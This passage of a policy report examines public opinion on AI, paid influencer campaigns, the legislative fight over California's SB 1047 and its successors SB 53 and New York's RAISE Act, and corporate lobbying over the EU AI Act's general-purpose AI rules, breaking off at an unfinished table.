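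These two explanations have different implications for AI. If politicians generally expect voters to be conservative, they will probably underestimate support for regulating AI companies. If insiders project their own views onto the public, an accelerationist in the White House and a safety advocate in a Senate office will each think the public agrees with them, and a feed full of like-minded people will not correct them.

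Journalists sometimes treat social media posts as a measure of public opinion. *Social Media as Public Opinion* (McGregor, 2019), which analyzed stories about the 2016 US election and drew on interviews with reporters, found that the press reported online sentiment alongside surveys and street interviews, even though the users did not resemble the electorate. Some of the reporters worried that they relied on it too much. *Agenda-Building durch Twitter?* (Metag and Rauchfleisch), a 2014 survey of Swiss journalists, found more limited use. They mostly used politicians' tweets for quotes or background.

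### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China.

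The poll took place in late September 2026, a little over two weeks after a researcher's viral resignation from Anthropic put AI risk in the news. The publicity might have raised the numbers, but surveys from the previous year showed much the same preferences. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to go as fast as possible. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 58% of the public worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

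On the speed of AI development and the rules for it, the public is much closer to the AI Safety camp and both populist camps than to the Tech Right, but its reasons mostly differ from those of the AI Safety camp. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, after job losses and harm to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The finding is more credible because it does not help the foundation's cause. The populist emphasis on workers fits these answers best, although the populists argue mostly away from X.

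The AI Populists may also misread the public. According to Gage, they believe that most people are open to the technology but object to the concentration of wealth and power around it. The AP-NORC answers only partly fit that belief, because they show worry about the pace of development itself.

Wide support doesn't mean that people care strongly. The AP-NORC poll asked about AI directly and let respondents call several goals very important, without asking them to rank AI against prices, health care or immigration. Very few respondents named AI in 2025 when Gallup asked its regular open question about the country's most important problem. Voters also have no obvious party to reward, since 23% trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, complains that too few people are acting to slow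 AI down. Gates is a former organizer arguing for more funding, but would be unlikely to make this complaint if many of the eight in ten Americans on one side of the question were volunteering.

How much people care about an issue can change faster than their opinion of it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling from Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week of the resignation than in the previous year.

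### Paid messages

Companies and advocacy groups pay for some of the posts about AI, which makes counts of posts or accounts less reliable. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles about AI for over a year. Some articles defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the articles promoted in at least two dozen campaigns urged caution about AI.

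Each influencer's shortened link passed through an address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links led to pages tagged with Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, as the source of the traffic. Archived code from the firm's website lists fees for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. The links and the code make it likely that the influencers were paid, but they rarely show who the client was. One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, an industry advocacy group. Urban Legend declined to comment. The outlet that reported this has ties to the Midas Project, a critic of AI companies.

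Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's planned multimillion-dollar ad campaign for federal rather than state regulation. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, the group later presented a mailing list built mostly through paid ads as evidence of "grassroots" activism. Transformer also reports that Public First Action, which says it is fighting "Big Tech", had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic.

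AI safety groups pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed this spending with the newspaper, whereas most of the posts that Model Republic traced carried no disclosure.

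Undisclosed deals with political influencers are easy to arrange. For *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, invented a consulting firm and offered 60 political influencers up to $2,000 for a TikTok video backing a congressional candidate, on condition that they hid the payment. Political Wire reports in *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) that 21 were interested and raised no objection, while five declined. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley warn in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (2026) that such posts can look like grassroots opinion.

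Coordination is harder to prove than payment. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets from September 2026 attacking AI safety advocates and found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry, its political groups or the White House. Others had no known ties, and some were on the left. Nine lines of attack spiked just after the resignation. A campaign could produce that pattern, but so could many annoyed people reacting to the same news.

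Paid posts are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but good evidence that somebody with money considers a policy worth fighting over. The same people may also be paying lobbyists or funding candidates.

### Influence without numbers

An unrepresentative camp can still have a lot of influence. Politicians hear from people who write, call, donate and vote in primaries, and one person who does these things matters more to them than several who would only express the same opinion in a poll. If Broockman and Skovron are right about who contacts legislators, a small, motivated group could change what politicians think the public wants without changing public opinion.

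AI is also a technical subject on which officials need advice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, donors worried about existential risk spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions. This gave them people inside AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, even though existential risk stayed at the bottom of the public's list of concerns.

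Deferring to experts doesn't settle which camp an official should listen to. Pew found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. Yet 56% of the experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, almost the same share as among the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, while Johnston notes that in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI lab employees backed developing ways to pace frontier AI.

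Money and prominence can also reduce a camp's influence. Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps had polarized the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to resist.

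## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

SB 1047 was the most debated state AI bill of 2024, and its written record is unusually full. The record includes ten amended versions, nine recorded votes, letters from companies and members of Congress, and the governor's message explaining his veto. Readers can therefore check which online claims led to changes in the bill's text and which reappeared in the governor's decision.

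### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, released an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, lists three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill and help its author pass it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from the AI Safety camp; the youth-led group Encode Justice; and Economic Security California Action. The last talked mostly about the "unchecked power" of Big Tech, which is closer to the AI Populists' position.

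The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that no publicly released model had yet used that much computing power, so the bill would at first have covered only the next generation.

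The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. Developers had four main sets of duties:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. They had to publish the plan, with redactions, and send it to the state attorney general.
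- Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm. They could not release it if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained.
- Each year, a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 an outside auditor had to check the company's work.
- After a safety incident, they had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

The attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing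 to train a covered model.

The first version of SB 1047 was stricter in one important way. Developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model, when they knew least about it. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes this determination as a reasonable belief that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

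### Nine votes in favor and one veto

The vote counts come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the legislature's record of actions. Some news reports and press releases gave slightly different numbers because they appeared before the final count.

| Date in 2024 | Who decided | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
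| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |
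| September 29 | Governor Newsom | | Veto |

Senate opposition to SB 1047 grew from one vote in May to nine in August, even though the bill had been softened. The online campaign and the heaviest lobbying both took place between those votes, so the vote counts alone are not enough to separate their effects.

A bill can be stopped at any stage in the table, so its opponents need to win only once. If a bill had a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent stages, its chance of becoming law would be about 35%. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that does well in one committee tends to do well in the next. Even so, the same amount of pressure helps a camp that wants to stop a bill more than one that wants to pass it.

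Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In August, the bill had received three more votes than that in the Senate but six fewer in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, and the veto stood even though 78 legislators had voted for the bill.

### The two online campaigns

Business groups opposed the bill before it became a fight on X. By April 3, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had called its requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government should handle the subject. Politico's California newsletter, in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), reported that "online vitriol exploded" after the Senate passed the bill on May 21, and that an industry group, Chamber of Progress, launched a petition in June.

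Two investors led the campaign against the bill. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, wrote an open letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, attacked the bill on its podcast and set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies. Both also owned stakes in OpenAI, and every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Newsletters and researchers joined in. Pirate Wires (2024), which was sympathetic to the opponents, collected a week of white papers, op-eds and letters in August. One post by Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and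 former Google executive, had more than a million views on X, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

Supporters of the bill were loud too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, endorsed it. Elon Musk, X's owner, posted on August 26 that California should probably pass it. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reported that actors including Mark Ruffalo and Mark Hamill posted in support of it in September. A forecaster counting views could easily have concluded that the supporters were ahead. In July, Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener on the fight between safety experts and venture capitalists: "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

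Several of the opponents' claims were false or misleading, but most of them pointed at something in the text that Wiener then changed.

| What opponents claimed | What the bill said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Companies certified compliance under penalty of perjury, which requires a willful false statement | Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August |
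| Developers had to prove that a model could not possibly do harm | They had to give "reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty | The standard became "reasonable care" in August |
| The "kill switch" would end open-source AI | Developers needed to be able to shut models down; Wiener said he never meant this to include copies out of their hands | By July the text limited the duty to models the developer controls |
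| The bill would catch startups | Early versions lacked the $100 million floor | Wiener added the floor for training by July, and the final text had a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| A new agency would have too much discretion | A Frontier Model Division would enforce the bill and could alter its thresholds | Wiener dropped the division in August, but kept a board to approve changes to the thresholds |

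The crudest claim was that developers could go to jail, as Y Combinator put it, "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that honest mistakes are not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the argument in its August 2 reply. It said officers would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody can measure, so they would pay lawyers to list every conceivable danger, and regulators would learn little from the lists. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely accused the firm of ignoring a sentence in the bill that directly contradicted its claim about certainty.

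Andreessen Horowitz also misread the thresholds in its letter. It said at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 calculations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the firm was counting the computing used to train models from scratch. However, the firm was right about the definition of a developer. Wiener said the bill covered any developer doing business in California, but the definition contains no such condition. Supporters also oversold the bill. Wiener's office described it as codifying commitments the largest companies had already made, but those voluntary commitments did not include state penalties or compulsory annual audits.

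The changes came partly through less public channels. Wiener complained that neither investor had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, but Anthropic did propose changes. In a July 23 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, it suggested holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of taking enforcement action before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The August version mostly adopted this approach, although the attorney general could still act on an imminent threat. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the result was about halfway between its own suggestions and the original bill.

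Committee staff negotiated other changes. At one Assembly hearing, Wiener thanked the chair's staff and accepted a set of amendments from their analysis, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. He told KQED that he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state faced a huge budget deficit. The deficit is a plausible reason to drop a new agency, even without complaints on X.

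These concessions did little to quiet the opponents. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance" and said they hardly addressed the concerns of universities and open-source developers. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), opponents acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith, but said the bill's basic fault was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Amendments could not meet that objection without replacing the bill.

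### Letters, lobbyists and polls

Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Google opposed it unless Wiener amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta expressed concerns. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Wiener answered that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his bill, but expected Congress to struggle to pass one. Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of Firefox, feared that developers who shared their models would be liable for what others did with them.

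Prominent members of Newsom's own party opposed the bill. On August 7 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill relied on safety tests and standards that did not yet exist. Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, also said the bill needed more work. Politico suggested that Pelosi might be protecting her daughter, a possible rival to Wiener for Pelosi's House seat, but Pelosi denied it.

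Lofgren's letter is the clearest case of an online claim reappearing in an official document. In it, she warned that "kill switches" would let a developer turn off an AI system at any time and nobody would build a product on such a system (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz and others had been making the same argument for weeks, and Wiener had already answered the open-source part of it by limiting the shutdown duty to models that developers control. Lofgren could have picked up the argument from lobbyists, startups in her district or X. Wiener wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that he first heard of her concerns through her letter.

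According to Encode Justice's rebuttal, *Setting the Record Straight*, the eight members were also wrong to write that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The rebuttal argued that the bill did not require developers to follow such guidance, and that the first of it had come out in July. The bill's final text supports the first point, since it required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

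On the other side, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in favor of the bill. The letter from Hollywood came in the last week of September, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Transformer cited a survey, commissioned by a sponsor's parent organization, that found 77% of Californians in favor, while the chamber of commerce's own poll found 28% in favor and 46% against. The two polls described the bill very differently, and most respondents had probably never heard of it, so both results reflect reactions to a brief description more than what people wanted Newsom to do.

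### Why Newsom vetoed it

The bill's loudest opponents preferred to attribute the veto to online opposition. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing "freedom to compute, over safetyism, doomerism, and decline". However, Newsom's veto message contains almost nothing from the online campaign and does not mention startups, jail, open source or China. He had heard the open-source argument, since he said at a Salesforce conference on September 17 that he worried the bill could have a chilling effect on the open-source community. In the final week, the most visible campaigning came from the bill's supporters.

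The wording of the message is closer to that of the House Democrats. Lofgren had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same seven words to describe federal work on AI. Lofgren called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and Newsom said the same of the technology. Like her, he asked for evidence before regulation. Such phrases are common in Washington and Sacramento, so the overlap does not prove that his staff worked from her letter, but it suggests that the objections he found useful were those from members of Congress.

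Newsom adopted only part of the opponents' case. Lofgren, OpenAI and the chamber of commerce all wanted to leave the subject to Washington, but he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

It is harder to test whether Newsom's own interests influenced his veto. Reporters widely expected him to run for president, and a national candidate has reasons to avoid a fight with wealthy technology donors and with Pelosi. His veto message began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor might stress this out of ambition, or because the state depends on the industry's taxes. He also signed many other AI bills that month, so he was willing to regulate the industry when the rules were less burdensome.

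Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 on its merits. He objected to singling out models by cost and scale, partly because the bill would miss small models that might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism, but the campaign against the bill had made the opposite complaint, that it would cover small developers. Newsom's objection is also hard to accept as the real reason for the veto, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

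The later law left out the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large penalties, which companies and their allies in Congress had fought. The best explanation of the veto is therefore probably pressure from industry and senior Democrats over the cost of the bill, combined with a sincere view that the science was not ready. The online campaign helped mobilize that pressure and supplied some of its arguments, but on this evidence Newsom could easily have reached the same decision without it.

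### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with a group of experts on rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Li, who had published an article against SB 1047 in August, thus helped lay the groundwork for the bill that followed it. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

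Wiener tried again in early 2025 with SB 53, a small bill that contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had said she supported. After the experts reported, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee added mandatory outside audits and approved the bill 9–0 despite renewed industry objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The final text did not include the audits. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

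New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill included a ban on risky releases much like the one in SB 1047. California's governor must sign or veto an ordinary bill as it stands, but New York's governor can sign one on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the changes brought it close to SB 53. New York therefore got a weaker law than the bill its legislature had passed, but avoided the one-year wait that followed the veto of SB 1047 in California.

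| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in company revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must write, follow and publish | Must write, follow and publish | Must write, follow and publish |
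| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must disclose any use of outside evaluators | None |
| Reporting incidents | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the state's emergency services office; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, to a new office in the financial regulator |
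| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who work on safety risks | No |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 53's penalties are much lower than SB 1047's would have been. A company that spent $100 million on computing could have owed $10 million for a first violation of SB 1047, and a company that spent $1 billion could have owed $100 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for either company's violation at $1 million.

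Public argument over the two later laws was quieter and took a different form. SB 53 gave its opponents less to post about, because it had no perjury clause, no "kill switch" and no ban on releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed it, whereas it had said only that the amended SB 1047's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Senator Scott Wiener's office still gathered praise from researchers and startup founders when the bill passed. In New York, the industry's most conspicuous response was a super PAC's campaign against Bores's run for Congress, announced before Hochul had acted on his bill. These comparisons rest on news coverage and letters, and a count of posts about each bill might change them.

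The opponents of SB 1047 can fairly say they won. Neither state has the provisions they most disliked, and the veto changed the substance of the rules more than their timing. SB 1047's audits and penalties for harm would have started on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, although some of the vetoed bill's other duties would have started a year earlier.

Supporters can also point to results. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which backed the bill, promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. Within 15 months, two large states had laws on frontier models. Newsom had agreed in writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe, which made it awkward to refuse a second, milder bill. Without SB 1047, he would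 have had much less reason to convene the experts whose report SB 53 relied on.

The supporters' reading better explains why a law exists, but the opponents' reading better explains what it contains. Online attention probably helped bring about a law by making the governor explain his decision on SB 1047. It is a poor explanation of the final terms, which came from the expert group, company lawyers and the two governors' offices. In September 2024, someone could have correctly predicted from the online argument that California would eventually regulate frontier models, but not that it would cap penalties at $1 million.

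### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety plan called for. OpenAI denied this and said its plan did not require them in that case. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which mostly holds companies to plans they write themselves, so a company with a vague plan is harder to catch than one with a precise plan. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, so a watchdog with a large following can publicize a violation but cannot sue over it.

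New York legislators passed the RAISE Act amendments they had agreed on with Hochul, and she signed them in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless federal attempts to override state AI laws stop it first.

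## The EU AI Act: lobbying over the text, away from public attention

Opponents of SB 1047 fought it on X, in podcasts and through form letters, while lobbyists fought over the European Union's AI Act mostly in private meetings and position papers. Some of these became public only because campaigners filed freedom of information requests. The Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most AI alone.

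The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. ChatGPT came out while negotiators were still writing the law, and within months an obscure question about definitions became front-page news. The chapter therefore shows what companies can get before and after the public starts paying attention.

### Quiet politics

Rules on hostile takeovers affect many people, because a takeover can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to them. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared these rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands and found that parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the subject. The book's chapter "Business Power and Democratic Politics" gives the main finding, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

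Politicians gain little from working on a subject that voters ignore, so they leave it to people who know it well. Many of those people work for companies or were appointed by them to expert committees. Journalists also rely on business people to explain the subject. Once voters care, politicians have a reason to take the decision back. Culpepper's example of a subject voters care about, in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, is executive pay, which anybody can understand and get angry about.

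Ten years later, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) added that business can win a noisy fight if it is united. Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms, though they lost votes on executive pay and immigration. He also argued that large technology companies now lobby for themselves instead of through associations, which lets governments play them off against one another. Some governments also depend on particular companies for growth, as Ireland does on American technology firms, and protect them even when politics is noisy.

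If Culpepper is right, the GPAI rules should have become stricter once the public started watching, and companies should have had the most success on technical details that few outsiders followed. The EU's procedure produces many such details because the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

### How GPAI entered the Act and nearly left it

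Most of this timeline comes from *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) and *Byte by byte* (2023), two reports by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence.

| Date | Who | What the text or proposal did about GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | Left it out, because duties depended on how people used AI |
| November 2021 | Council | Mentioned it for the first time in a compromise text |
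| 2022 | French presidency of the Council | Proposed checks that GPAI providers would carry out themselves |
| December 2022 | Council | Agreed that some high-risk duties should apply, but told the Commission to work out which ones later |
| March 2023 | Parliament's two lead negotiators | Proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Created duties for "foundation models" without making them high-risk by default |
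| October 2023 | Trilogue | Discussed tiers, with outside vetting of the most capable models |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Opposed any binding rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Trilogue | Agreed on light duties for all GPAI models and heavier ones for the most capable |

The Council had already been discussing general-purpose AI (GPAI) for a year when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and left-wing members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had proposed treating GPAI as high-risk. But both institutions were about to postpone the difficult decisions about regulating it. The Council had left them to the Commission, and a note on a Parliament draft in early 2023 said negotiators would deal with GPAI separately. By June, Parliament had written duties for foundation models into its position.

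This supports Culpepper's argument, since companies had opposed any GPAI rules and lost ground when the public took notice. The attention came from a product that millions were using and from news coverage of it. An online faction would have trouble attracting that much attention.

Lobbying increased along with the attention. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month that year. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that this pressure persuaded Parliament to drop the high-risk label. The pressure may have contributed, but conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss had their own objection, that the label would cover many harmless activities. The timing also suggests the proposal caused most of the meetings.

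The November objection was a greater threat. France had chaired the Council in 2022 when the first GPAI duties appeared, but the chair is supposed to broker a compromise, so the text may not have reflected France's own wishes. The French company Mistral AI launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral since its founding, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government between June and November, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, according to a press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two partner groups.

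Parliament's negotiators walked out over the three governments' position. With European elections due in June 2024, a long stalemate could have prevented the Act from passing. The December deal kept binding rules but made them lighter than Parliament had proposed.

The GPAI rules thus came closest to disappearing when public interest in AI was high, which a simple version of quiet politics does not easily explain. Culpepper's point about governments and favored companies explains it better. France and Germany each wanted a domestic AI industry and had a start-up that could plausibly claim to be the beginning of one. The public was also paying more attention to the technology than to the negotiations. As with the virus and masks in Switzerland, attention to a problem is different from attention to a remedy, and few ChatGPT users probably had a view on who should test a foundation model.

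### What the lobbying figures count

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 565 of 1,012 meetings | MEPs' reported meetings on AI with companies and trade associations, up to mid-January 2023 | Meetings that MEPs chose not to report, and meetings with their assistants |
| 185 of 277 meetings (66%) | The same, for 2023 up to October 12 | The same |
| 84 of 97 meetings (86%) | Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI with companies and trade associations in 2023 | Meetings with more junior staff |
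| About 150 companies | Signatures on an open letter against Parliament's GPAI rules | How much each company cared or did |
| €113 million in 2023, €151 million in 2025 | The digital industry's declared yearly spending on EU lobbying | How much of it concerned AI |

People often quote the first figure as "at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act", the wording that PYMNTS carried. Schyns counted any meeting whose listed subject mentioned AI or a parliamentary committee on AI, so some of the 565 probably had little to do with the Act. The count may also have missed meetings, because only the MEPs who led work on a bill had to report theirs. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI, which Schyns found hard to believe. One assistant told her that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, because assistants do the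 drafting.

Corporate Europe Observatory counts meetings from public records, so other researchers can check its work, but it wants to restrict the industry's access and chooses headlines that support that goal. Its 2024 press release gives 78% for the Commission's 2023 meetings, while its earlier report gave 86%, with no explanation for the difference in the release.

The 66% business share of MEPs' meetings on AI is also less unusual than it sounds. Euronews (2025) reported that nearly 37% of the Commission's meetings on all subjects since its new term began were with companies and almost 30% were with trade associations, or about two-thirds in total. The comparison is rough because it involves different institutions and years, but it suggests that business had its normal advantage in Parliament. Its share of the Commission's AI meetings was clearly higher than normal. Only 12 of those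 97 meetings were with civil society groups, and Google alone had ten.

Meeting counts measure access, which can differ from influence. The center-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held about 40% of Parliament's seats but reported 61% of the industry meetings that Schyns counted. Both groups also proposed lighter duties for general-purpose AI than the left did. Companies may have persuaded them, or may have met with people who already agreed. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* quotes a transparency campaigner who thinks Big Tech does choose whom to meet, since it has fewer meetings with the Socialists and Democrats, another very large group.

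The spending figures come from the EU's transparency register, where organizations declare their own budgets. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) puts the total at €97 million in 2021 and reports that it had risen by more than half by 2025. Meta spent the most, about €10 million a year. These totals also include lobbying on competition, content moderation and telecoms rules, so they are not the amount spent on the AI Act alone.

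### Who got what in the text

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments and the Commission. Meta's 134-page paper copied the negotiators' table, which had a column for each institution's position, and put "Meta's suggestion" where the draft agreement would normally go. The table below compares some of the companies' requests with the final Act.

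| What companies asked for | Who asked | What the final Act did |
|---|---|---|
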